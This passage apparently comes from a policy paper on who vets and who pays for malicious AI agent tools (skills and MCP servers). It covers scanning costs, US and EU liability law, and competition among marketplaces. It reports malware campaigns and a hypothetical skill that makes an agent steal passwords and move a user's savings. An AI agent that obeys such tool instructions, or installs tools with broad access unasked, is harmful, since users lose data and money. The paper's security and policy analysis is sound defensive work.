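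In November the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, Pogorelec writes in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Pogorelec doesn't say when the skills were listed or whether they had passed a scan. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that later that month, a fake copy of a popular coding skill was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans. ThreatRoundup adds in *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) that the firm AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories containing the same malware, 413 of them copies of other repositories. Removing one marketplace listing does little about these repositories.

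Many of these reports come from companies that sell protection and so have a reason to publicise the failures. But OpenClaw, Vercel and Microsoft all removed skills after such reports, which suggests the findings were sound.

### What continuous review costs

A tool can change after an operator has approved it, so review has to continue for as long as the tool is listed.

Automated review is cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues paid about one cent per skill to have a language model compare it with its project, and about a fifth of a cent when the model could reuse text it had already processed. They kept the price down by showing the model only excerpts. At one cent each, checking 98,380 skills once would cost about $1,000. Checking them every day would cost about $350,000 a year, or $75,000 at the lower price.

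Repeated scans also produce new false alarms, because a language model's output can vary even when its input doesn't. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84% got the same verdict. Most of the changes involved skills already under suspicion, but the researchers estimate that about 2% of harmless verdicts would change too. Among 98,223 harmless skills, that is nearly 2,000 new alarms from a single rescan, even if no developer had changed anything. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take about 490 hours.

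An operator can avoid most of this by rescanning only the skills whose files have changed. But many skills use outside software. Of the 2,871 skills in the same study that declare such software, 99% leave the version of at least one component open, so what they run can change while their own files stay the same. For a remote MCP server, the operator has no files to compare.

Human review of updates costs far more than the scans. Suppose developers release ten new versions of each skill a year, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of them. Reviewers would have to check about 49,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, those would take 12,300 hours and cost about $740,000 a year, nearly ten times the cost of the first check. If reviewers read only the changed lines and needed three minutes for each false alarm, the cost would fall to about $150,000.

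### Whether operators would pay for this themselves

If each harmful tool causes $10,000 of loss, as the earlier break-even example assumed, the 149 malicious skills that the illustrative scanner catches would have caused $1.49 million. Scanning everything and checking the alarms costs about $77,000, so an operator that bore at least about 5.2% of the harm would pay for it unprompted.

Running the flagged skills first, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did, lowers this further. One reviewer could check the 762 remaining cases for about $11,400. Even with a few thousand dollars of computing added, the operator would need to bear only about 1% of the harm for review to be worth its cost. An agent maker could lose that much from one or two angry customers per harmful tool.

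Checking updates is harder to justify. If it prevented another $1.49 million of loss a year, the operator would spend $740,000 on reviewers only if it bore at least half of that loss. If each check took three minutes, bearing about 11% would be enough.

AI has made the first scan cheap enough for most operators to fund without legal pressure, and Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenClaw all do. Having people check the results is still expensive. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 25,504 skills that ClawHub rated suspicious would take about 6,400 hours, more than three people work in a year. OpenClaw shows users a warning instead, which saves the foundation about $380,000 but leaves each user to investigate alone.

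Operators could spend less by having people review only the skills with the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Pandey and colleagues suggest starting with skills that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. These made up 10% of their sample. If ClawHub had the same share, that would be about 6,700 skills, which a person could check in 1,700 hours for around $100,000. An agent maker with millions of subscribers could easily afford this, but the foundation behind ClawHub would need most of one employee's year to do the work.

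## Who bears the loss under current law in the United States and the European Union

Neither an agent maker nor a foundation has much reason to pay for careful review if the law leaves the losses with users. A hypothetical case shows who bears them under current law. A marketplace lists a free skill that sorts household bills. A user installs it, and it copies their passwords and moves $40,000 of their savings to an untraceable account. The developer registered under a false name and has disappeared.

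### If the savings were in a bank

The bank is the first place for a user to seek repayment, since it bears the loss above the customer's legal limit. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally limits a customer's loss to $50 if they report the theft within two business days of discovering it. The EU's second Payment Services Directive sets a similar limit of €50, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

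Agents make this less certain. The US rules generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means to do so. If a skill's instructions cause an agent to make a payment, the bank could argue that this exception applies because the customer gave the agent the login. The rules predate AI agents and don't settle the point.

Because the bank pays for a refund, the refund protects the user but gives the marketplace no reason to check its listings. EU lawmakers plan to change that with payment rules they provisionally agreed in November 2025, which would make a platform reimburse banks for the refunds if it knows about fraudulent content and leaves it up. Platforms would then have a reason to remove known fraud quickly, but not to look for it, since they would owe nothing for fraud they didn't know about.

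No bank holds the money in a cryptocurrency wallet that only the user controls. The rest of this case assumes the savings were in such a wallet, so the remaining parties who might have to cover the loss are the marketplace's operator and the agent's maker.

### How Section 230 treats operators that look

Early US rulings gave online services a reason not to check what they carried, because checking could make them liable. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York ruled that CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter it hadn't reviewed. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York state judge held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, largely because it screened its message boards.

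EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) cites the Prodigy decision in explaining why Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. The section contains two protections:

- Courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.
- A service isn't liable for removing objectionable material in good faith, or for giving others the technical means to block it.

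In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied the second protection to a security company whose software had blocked another company's program as malicious. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court refused to protect blocking that a company allegedly did to hurt a competitor. So a developer can rarely win damages when a marketplace removes a good skill by mistake, but might if the operator sells a rival skill.

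Section 230 therefore lets an operator scan skills without incurring liability, but doesn't reward it for doing so. The operator owes nothing for the stolen $40,000, whether it scanned the skill and missed the theft or never scanned it at all.

### The fake wallet in Apple's store

The closest real case to the stolen savings concerns Toast Plus, an iPhone app that posed as a cryptocurrency wallet. Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao sued Apple for letting the app into its store. Diep lost $5,000 and Nagao lost $500,000, according to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230 Ruling*.

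In *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of most of the plaintiffs' claims. Seven claims, including negligence and violations of computer-crime, wiretapping and data-privacy laws, depended on Apple's role in approving, monitoring or failing to remove the app. The court treated those as a publisher's decisions, which Section 230 protects. A user who argues that the marketplace should have caught the bill-sorting skill would probably lose for the same reason.

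Three consumer-protection claims survived Section 230 because they were about Apple's own statements, not information "provided" by someone else. Apple had described its store as safe and trusted and had explained how it reviewed apps. But the plaintiffs hadn't explained why these statements would mislead a reasonable customer or how they had relied on them. The court let them try again without deciding whether the claims had merit.

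Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that this lets plaintiffs get around Section 230 by suing over what a store says about safety instead of what it published. The concern is reasonable, because nearly every store says it is safe. But a store that attracts customers by describing its review process can fairly be expected to describe it accurately.

The ruling isn't binding precedent, and a more recent one reached the opposite result. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge used Section 230 to dismiss claims that Google had falsely advertised its Play Store as safe. The case appears to be *Hemry v. Google*, decided on 28 September 2026. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet says that case concerned a fraudulent investment app called Watsans. The plaintiff may amend the complaint.

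More decisions may follow. 9to5Mac reports that Danyell Shin sued Apple in 2025 over Swiftcrypt, an app that allegedly posed as a trading platform. Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed* reports that Apple has asked a judge to dismiss a suit accusing it of failing to warn customers about fake wallets. Apple argues that the plaintiffs want to hold it liable for what criminals did.

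Even an operator that expects to win a lawsuit has to pay lawyers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability but doesn't protect a company from being sued. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a company that loses an early Section 230 argument can no longer appeal immediately. Apple can afford the longer case that can result, but for a foundation like ClawHub's, legal fees could exceed the damages.

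### What a "Verified" label adds

American law treats inadequate vetting differently from false claims about vetting. Under *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam advertisements, courts in the Ninth Circuit ask where the defendant's duty comes from and what it requires. Section 230 bars the claim if the duty comes from publishing, or if the defendant could meet it only by monitoring what other people post.

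In *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025), Judge Edward Davila explains that Section 230 blocks a negligence claim against a company that undertakes to remove harmful material but does it carelessly, because removal is a publisher's job. If the company promised a particular person that it would remove the material, however, that person can sue over the broken promise. Someone misled by a false statement can also sue.

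Suppose a marketplace had labelled the bill-sorting skill "Verified", with a note that staff had reviewed its security. The label's legal effect depends on what the staff did:

| What happened | Can the user get past Section 230? |
|---|---|
| Staff reviewed the skill carefully and missed the theft | Probably not, since the statement was true |
| Staff reviewed it carelessly | Unclear: the review is publishing, but the label is the operator's own statement |
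| Nobody reviewed it | Probably, but the user must also show that they relied on the label |

A California case supports the user in the second situation. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, then slipped in them and was injured. The court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation because the publisher had presented itself as having examined the product. Courts would now have to reconcile that reasoning with Section 230.

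A promise in an operator's terms can have a similar effect. After the Ninth Circuit sent *Calise* back to the trial court, the judge let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim based on Facebook's statement that it would "take appropriate action" against harmful content, according to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*. Anthropic's promise of "initial and ongoing reviews" of connectors is at least as specific. A user would still have to show that Anthropic made the promise to users and then broke it.

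Governments can also act against false labels. The US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe settled in 2014 for $200,000. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reports that a New Mexico jury found in 2026 that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platform. Such cases can deter false labels even when no individual user could afford to sue.

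These rules encourage accurate labels, but they also encourage operators to say little about their reviews. An operator that reviews every tool without mentioning it runs less risk than one that does the same reviews and advertises them. That may be why OpenAI tells users that the plugins it reviews aren't "verified by OpenAI".

### Disclaimers and indemnities

US courts enforce most liability disclaimers. In *Diep*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Apple's terms might limit its liability for breach of contract or warranty and for some wrongs by third parties. But under California and Maryland law, Apple "cannot disclaim liability for its own false, misleading, or fraudulent statements". OpenAI's "own risk" terms would therefore probably help it against a claim that it failed to detect a theft, but not against a claim that it lied about its checks.

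The developer's indemnity doesn't change what the user can claim, and it is worthless to the operator here because the developer has disappeared.

### Whether a marketplace is a seller

A user could avoid Section 230 by suing the operator as the seller of a defective product rather than as a publisher. Sellers are strictly liable for defective products, and Amazon customers have sued Amazon on this basis when the third-party seller couldn't pay or be found.

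In *Erie v. Amazon* (2019), a headlamp sold by an outside seller and stored and shipped by Amazon caught fire and burned down a house. The insurer, which had paid the owners more than $300,000, sued Amazon. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 didn't protect Amazon because the claim concerned a sale, not publishing. But Amazon won because it had never owned the headlamp and so wasn't a seller under Maryland law.

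In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and badly burned the buyer. The seller, a Hong Kong company trading under another name, didn't respond to the suit. A California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable, partly because Amazon had taken the payment, stored the battery, shipped it in Amazon packaging and controlled communication between buyer and seller. The court added that Amazon might be the only business in the chain of sale that the victim could reach, and that it could press sellers to make their products safer. This reasoning is close to the economic case for residual liability.

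Not every state has followed California. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon wasn't a seller of a remote control whose battery a toddler had swallowed, even though the actual seller couldn't be located.

Even under *Bolger*, the victim probably couldn't recover the stolen savings, because strict product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses. The marketplace also charged nothing for the skill.

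It isn't clear that a skill is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, though it suggested software might be. A skill can contain both ideas and software, so the answer could depend on which part caused the harm.

Seller liability encourages a marketplace to check what it sells, but also to avoid handling storage, payment and delivery.

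### Marketplaces that handle payments

The casino-app suits could matter to any marketplace that takes a commission. Apple, Google and Meta offer apps in which people spend real money on virtual chips for simulated slot machines. The plaintiffs say this is illegal gambling and that the companies broke the law by processing the payments, of which they keep 30%. One plaintiff estimates having spent $220,000, and a store that processed all of it would have kept $66,000.

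Judge Davila had already ruled that Section 230 barred claims about promoting the apps or advising their developers. In September 2025 he held that it doesn't bar claims about the payments. Processing a payment is an ordinary business activity, and the same gambling laws apply to PayPal, which publishes no apps. He dismissed some of the claims, including those under California law, on other grounds.

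In its April appeal brief, Apple (2026) argues that processing payments is part of publishing apps and that liability would force it to monitor the apps. The judge answered the monitoring argument by saying that the companies could let outside firms process the payments. This might cost them billions in commission, but they wouldn't have to look at any app. EPIC described the appeal as pending in July 2026.

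If the ruling stands, it will discourage operators from profiting from illegal tools, but they could comply without checking anything. A marketplace that charges nothing would have another reason not to introduce a commission, which could have paid for reviewers. The ruling wouldn't help the victim in the stolen-savings case, because the skill was free and the thief moved the money without using the marketplace.

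### When the agent chooses the tool

So far, the user has found the skill without the agent's help. If the user instead asks the agent to organise some bills, and the agent finds the skill, says it looks reliable and installs it, the agent's maker has done more than host someone else's work.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects even ordinary recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it didn't protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. The Ninth Circuit had earlier treated recommendations as part of publishing, which Section 230 protects, and the Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in 2025. A marketplace that only ranks skills in a list is therefore probably protected in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, but its protection is less certain in Pennsylvania, which is in the Third.

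A sentence written by the agent's model, such as "this skill looks reliable", is harder to defend. No developer wrote it, so it is difficult to call it information that someone else provided. The nearest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, about scam advertisements. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) explains that a company loses Section 230 protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. Meta's tools had automatically altered and optimised the ads, and in March 2026 the judge let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud proceed.

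Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* distinguishes choosing an audience for an ad, which Section 230 protects, from changing the ad itself. An agent that repeats a developer's description of a tool word for word might therefore be protected, but one that rewrites the description to sound more convincing probably wouldn't be.

The EZ Lynk case involves something closer to a tool marketplace. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes EZ Lynk as a type of app store for programs that customise vehicles. The US government says some of the programs disabled pollution controls. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let the government's case continue because it alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with the programs' makers. An agent maker that helps outside developers build tools could face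 the same argument.

Installing the skill is an action rather than a statement. The user could argue that the agent was badly designed because it gave an unknown skill access to passwords without asking. The Ninth Circuit allowed a similar design claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged them to drive dangerously fast. Snap could have fixed the design without monitoring anyone's messages.

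The agent's maker is thus the defendant most likely to pay in the US, although no ruling discussed here involves an agent installing a harmful tool. If courts hold agent makers responsible for their agents' choices, they will encourage vetting more than any current American rule does. A maker would want to check every tool that its agent can install unprompted.

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 can still lose. In *Bouck*, the judge later dismissed the suit because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' claims (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). In *Ginsberg v. Google* (2022), which concerned the messaging app Telegram, the judge found that running the Play Store gave Google no general duty to the public. Goldman (2022), in *Section 230 Protects Google for Including Telegram In Its App Store*, concludes that Google would have won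 even without Section 230.

A bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced in December 2025 would repeal Section 230 after two years. Repeal would remove one of the operator's defences, as well as its protection when it removes material in good faith. The user would still need a law that made the operator responsible for a stranger's theft. Durbin's AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025, would create such a responsibility by treating AI systems as products, though it is aimed more at agent makers than at marketplaces. Both bills will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

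### The EU's hosting exemption

If the user lives in the EU, the operator's main defence is in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 6, a provider that stores other people's content is not liable for it unless the provider knows the content is illegal and fails to remove it quickly. In a claim for damages, being aware of facts that made the illegality apparent counts as knowing.

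The marketplace operator in the example would therefore owe nothing if it had no warning about the skill. If a security firm had sent a clear report a month before the theft and the operator had ignored it, the exemption would no longer apply, but the user would still need a rule in national law that made the operator liable. In the US, Section 230 would probably protect the operator even after the report.

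The older EU rules had no equivalent of Section 230's protection for voluntary checks. Lefouili and Madio describe the concern that this gave platforms a reason not to monitor. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act partly addresses this concern by providing that an operator that investigates in good faith and with care doesn't lose its liability exemption merely because it investigated.

But the operator can still lose the exemption because of what it finds. If a skill that ClawHub's system had rated suspicious later stole someone's savings, the victim would point to the rating as evidence that the operator was aware of the danger. The operator could reply that a suspicion doesn't make a crime apparent, but an operator that had never scanned the skill wouldn't need that defense. So the exemption still gives operators a slight incentive not to scan, particularly those that can afford a scanner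 but not people to check its alarms.

Governments also cannot use the act to require scanning, because Article 8 forbids them to impose a general duty to monitor stored content or to search actively for illegal activity. They can still order an operator to remove a particular skill.

### When the operator must know who the developer is

The Digital Services Act requires some marketplaces to check traders' identities. Article 30 covers platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders (people who sell in the course of business). Before a trader can use the platform, the operator must collect a name, address, contact details, identity document, payment account details and any trade-register number. It must make its best efforts to check that these are reliable and complete. Under Article 31, it must also make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list any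 of the products as illegal.

If the operator learns that a trader sold an illegal product, Article 32 requires the operator to tell consumers who bought the product in the past six months. Operators of agent-tool marketplaces have often not told people who had already installed a harmful skill that it was harmful.

These rules give marketplace operators a reason to carry out checks, because Article 54 lets users claim compensation for losses that result when an operator breaks them. A user whose savings were stolen could argue that a proper identity check would have deterred the thief, but this would be hard to prove because thieves can use stolen documents.

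The rules also have large gaps. They don't apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, unless the platform is among the EU's very largest. The foundation behind ClawHub, with about ten full-time staff, would probably be exempt. The rules also don't cover hobbyists, so a thief can try to avoid them by claiming to be one. And it isn't clear that installing a free skill creates the kind of contract the act covers.

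### Labels and agents under EU law

Article 6 has an exception that could matter more for agents than for ordinary shops. A platform can't use the exemption against consumer-protection claims if an average consumer would believe that the platform, or someone under its control, supplied the product. One example in the act's preamble is a platform that hides the trader's identity until after the sale.

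A "Verified" label alone probably doesn't create that belief if the listing names the developer. The belief would be easier to show if the agent chose and installed the skill in the background, because the user might never see the developer's name and could reasonably think the skill was part of the agent. An agent maker can reduce this risk by showing who made each tool, even without checking what the tool does.

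A false label is unlawful in the EU too. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims to consumers and entitles anyone harmed by them to remedies, including compensation. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a court can disregard a one-sided disclaimer that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. OpenAI's "own risk" wording is therefore less likely to be enforceable in the EU than in California.

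### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a skill released in October 2026 still comes under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. If one is late, its residents can't rely on the directive directly against a private company.

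The directive can reach a platform when the manufacturer can't be found. Suppose a paid skill deletes a family's photographs:

1. The family looks for a manufacturer, importer or other responsible business in the EU and finds none.
2. It asks the platform to identify one, or to say who supplied the skill.
3. The platform has a month to answer.
4. If it can't, it is liable as if it were a distributor, but only if an average consumer would have thought that the platform or someone under its control supplied the skill.

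This rewards an operator for knowing who its developers are, and especially for listing those with a business in the EU, but it doesn't directly reward reading their code. The operator can't use its terms to escape this liability.

But the directive wouldn't cover the $40,000 stolen from the user. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted personal data, so the family that lost its photographs might have a claim. Its preamble excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, the main harms caused by a skill that steals passwords. National law may still help the user, but the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

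The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, which includes many skills. A company that builds such a skill into its own commercial agent becomes responsible for any defect in the combined product, so it has a strong reason to check what it bundles. According to the preamble, a company doesn't consent to the connection of an outside product merely by making it possible or by recommending a brand. An agent maker could therefore take less risk by recommending a skill than by building it in.

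Instructions are a problem here as well, because the preamble says that information isn't a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The same reasoning might rule out liability for a skill that causes harm through its written instructions.

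### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. From 11 December 2027, companies that sell software in the EU must assess its security risks, release it without known exploitable weaknesses and fix new ones for a support period, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

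A thief will ignore the act, but it should have more effect on careless developers, whose tools an attacker can exploit. The act excludes non-commercial open-source software. It also doesn't count a stand-alone online service as a product, so many remote MCP servers may fall outside it. Because it defines software as computer code, it's unclear whether it covers a skill made only of prose.

A marketplace may have duties as a distributor. It would have to check that a product carries the EU's CE mark and the required documents, and stop supplying any product it has reason to believe is unsafe. But hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself make someone a distributor, according to the act's preamble. Open registries will therefore probably escape these duties, which would leave their incentives unchanged. A company that supplies tools as part of its business may be subject to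 them, and would then have more reason to check a tool's documents than its behaviour.

### Who pays for the stolen savings

In the table, the savings were in a wallet that only the user controlled, except in the two rows about banks.

| Rule | Who bears the $40,000 | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| US and EU bank refund rules | Usually the bank | Neutral for the marketplace |
| EU payment rules agreed in 2025, once they apply | The bank, then a platform that knew of the fraud and left it up | Removing after a warning, not looking |
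| US: Section 230 | The user | Neutral; makes looking safe |
| US: false statements about vetting | The operator, if the user relied on a false label or promise | Accurate labels, or saying little |
| US: seller liability | The user in most states, and probably in California | Checking, or staying out of sales |
| US: the casino-app ruling on payments | The user, because the skill was free | Not handling payments |
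| US: an agent that recommends or installs the skill | Unsettled; possibly the agent's maker | Looking, if courts hold the maker liable |
| EU: hosting exemption | The user, unless the operator knew and national law makes it liable | Slightly, not looking |
| EU: trader checks | The user, unless a missed check caused the loss | Looking at identity; neutral for small firms |
| EU: Product Liability Directive | The user, because the loss is purely financial | Knowing who the developer is |
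| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | The user, because the act provides fines and not compensation | Looking by commercial suppliers; neutral for open registries |

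## Whether competition between marketplaces leads to too little vetting

The law still leaves most losses with users, so marketplace operators vet tools mainly for commercial reasons, which depend partly on their rivals. An operator may vet more to win users from a less careful marketplace. It may also vet less, because slow checks reduce its listings or because it expects a rival to find the harmful tools first.

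### The marketplaces and how much they overlap

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) counted 155 possible directories of MCP servers in November. Of these, 39 were company registries, single-vendor catalogues or plugin directories, and 23 duplicated another directory. The 41 that the study could use were eight official registries and software makers' catalogues, 15 commercial directories and 18 curated lists.

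The marketplaces vary enormously in size. For *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) collected listings from 17 marketplaces and kept the 368,754 whose code they could access. The table shows some of these marketplaces.

| Marketplace | Operator | Listings with reachable code |
|---|---|---|
| mcpmarket.cn | Lingxi Yidong (China) | 134,905 |
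| Glama | Glama LLC (US) | 57,696 |
| MCP World | Baidu (China) | 44,611 |
| MCP Market | Sitka Labs (Canada) | 28,409 |
| PulseMCP | Antanavicius and others (US) | 21,355 |
| Smithery | Clavia (US) | 2,906 |
| Cline's marketplace | Cline Bot, maker of a coding agent (US) | 194 |

The 368,754 listings cover 124,267 different servers, an average of about three listings each. That average overstates how many marketplaces carry a typical server, because mcpmarket.cn alone has more listings than there are servers and so must list some of them repeatedly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that in March 2025, when the market was much smaller, 3,494 servers were on MCP.so alone and 862 were on all three of MCP.so, PulseMCP and Glama.

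Skills seem to overlap less. Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved about 160,000 from ClawHub, SkillsDirectory and skills.sh, and about 9% duplicated skills they already had. Most of these skills are hosted on GitHub, and the marketplaces mainly help people find them. Developers don't have to submit their skills to skills.sh, which adds a skill when somebody downloads it with the site's command-line program, if usage reporting is on.

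### Waiting for a rival to find the harmful tool

Suppose five marketplaces list the same malicious tool. Detecting it costs $1,000 and saves each marketplace $400. The discovery is worth $2,000 in all, but a marketplace that pays for it alone loses $600. Each marketplace therefore does better to wait for another to detect the tool and then copy the result.

Full liability wouldn't solve this, since the $400 could already be all the harm at each marketplace. The problem arises whenever several marketplaces offer the same tool and none has enough at stake to pay for vetting it alone.

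Reporting discoveries to rivals costs little, but it doesn't repay the finder. Marketplaces do better by exchanging discoveries. Suppose five marketplaces each agree to find one of five such tools and tell the others. Each spends $1,000 and avoids five losses of $400, for a net gain of $1,000. A marketplace that secretly stopped searching would save $1,000 and lose only $400 from the tool it failed to find, so the members would need a way to catch it, such as planting harmless test tools.

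The marketplaces could instead share the bill for one search:

| Marketplaces that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $200 | $200 | None left out |
| Four | $250 | $150 | $400 |
| Three | $333 | $67 | $400 |
| Two | $500 | Loss of $100 | $400 |

The pool survives if two marketplaces drop out, but not if three do. Members could keep their findings secret to make the others join, since a marketplace would rather pay $200 than lose $400. But until the others joined, users of the marketplaces outside the pool would be exposed to a tool that members already knew was harmful.

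Pooling also doesn't increase the small share of the harm that each operator bears. If users lose $400 at each marketplace and operators bear 5% of that, the discovery saves the five operators only $100 in total. They would have to bear half of the harm for a jointly funded search to pay for itself. A search this expensive may therefore need both pooling and greater liability for operators.

Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, expects competing agent platforms to spend too little on a common verification standard, because each would like its rivals to pay. Xie models developers moving their performance records between platforms, but sharing malware reports raises the same problem. Suppose one marketplace must spend $10,000 to publish its findings in a standard format, another must spend $10,000 to read them, and each gains $15,000 if both do so. Whichever goes first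 risks losing its $10,000, so both may keep doing nothing, even though each would be $5,000 better off if they acted together. An agreement that binds each only if the other joins removes the risk, and a standards body can cut the cost.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) proposes going further, with a common skill marketplace run by a neutral party. At present, a scan in one catalogue gives users no information about skills from another. A common marketplace could scan each version once and show everyone the results. It would still need funding, and it couldn't guarantee that the combination of skills on someone's machine is safe.

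Some checks could be built into the protocol itself. Pouryousef and colleagues found 6,499 paid advertisements in the answers that MCP servers returned to agents, and only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. The servers' developers had inserted most of the ads themselves, so a few advertising networks could not fix the problem. The researchers propose a standard label inside MCP results, which any agent could show to its user. No single marketplace would have to pay for this, but developers would have to label their ads honestly.

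### Removals that don't reach the copies

When one marketplace finds a harmful tool, other marketplaces benefit only if they act on the finding. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which the hosting platforms removed the malicious skills within twelve hours of hearing about them, but copies stayed up on aggregator sites and in other people's code repositories. The attackers had also put the same installation file in seven places, so removing one copy left the other six available.

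Older software markets have the same gap. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) examined 74 malicious versions of Go programming language packages after their source had disappeared from GitHub. Go's download service, which keeps its own copies, still supplied all 74.

A marketplace can avoid stale copies by sending users straight to the source, as skills.sh does, but it then depends on whoever controls the source. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories, which an attacker could have taken over. ClawHub largely avoids this risk by storing the skills itself, but its operator has to find out when skills are removed elsewhere.

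Free riding can't explain all the delay, because some operators ignore findings they can get for free. Chrome's and Edge's removals were an average of 551 days apart, even though Google's malware labels were public. Marketplaces can also ignore the MCP Registry's deletions.

Sharing can also spread mistakes, because scanners rarely agree. Going by the skills.sh results, marketplaces that removed every skill that any scanner flagged would lose nearly a third of their skills, most of them probably harmless. Marketplaces should therefore share confirmed cases and the evidence, which takes more work than copying a list.

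### Rivalry over the size of the catalogue

Slow review hurts an operator more when developers can list the same tool elsewhere. Suppose developers release 1,000 tools a month and send each to two marketplaces. One lists them within an hour, while the other reviews them for two weeks first. At any moment the slower marketplace lacks about 470 tools that its rival has. Someone who wants one of them goes to the rival and may stay there.

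Apple has less reason to worry about losing developers to marketplaces that vet less. When it was the only source of iPhone apps, developers had to wait for its reviewers or give up on iPhone users. No agent-tool marketplace has comparable control over developers.

However, the number of listings is a poor guide to what users would lose under stricter review. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those the registry lists as npm packages. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with an agent, and 37.5% never started. A marketplace could delete the servers that don't start without depriving anybody of a working tool, but a marketplace that competes on catalogue size has a reason to keep them.

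Users can also often replace a rejected tool. Tang and colleagues sorted 1.3 million functions from MCP servers by what they do, and found that 74% have at least 20 alternatives. For instance, eighteen functions send an email through Gmail, and a marketplace that rejects one of them loses little. But nearly a quarter of the capabilities they identified each depend on a single function, and rejecting one of those functions sends its users elsewhere. So competition over catalogues most discourages careful review of unusual tools, which are also the ones that the fewest people have tried.

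Competition can instead increase vetting if users can see how carefully each marketplace checks. Hua and Spier extend their model to two marketplaces, where developers join both and each user joins only one, for free. Each operator then audits more to attract the other's users. If the marketplaces are nearly identical in other ways, they may increase auditing until they have spent all their profit on it.

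In the earlier example, operators earn $2 per interaction and would ideally catch 14% of harmful interactions, but they would actually catch 87%. For each harmful interaction on the marketplace, they would spend about $38 to prevent about $12 of loss to society. Full liability would reduce this excess because users who expect compensation for everything no longer care which marketplace is safer, so each operator goes back to catching 18%.

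Users of agent-tool marketplaces can easily see whether a tool is missing, but not how carefully the operator checks the tools it lists, and Anthropic's documentation now warns that "Verification isn't a security audit". Until users can judge safety as easily as selection, competition will probably reward speed and selection more than careful review. Publishing the results of independent tests, such as the share of planted test tools that each marketplace caught, would change that balance.

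### When users can go around the directory

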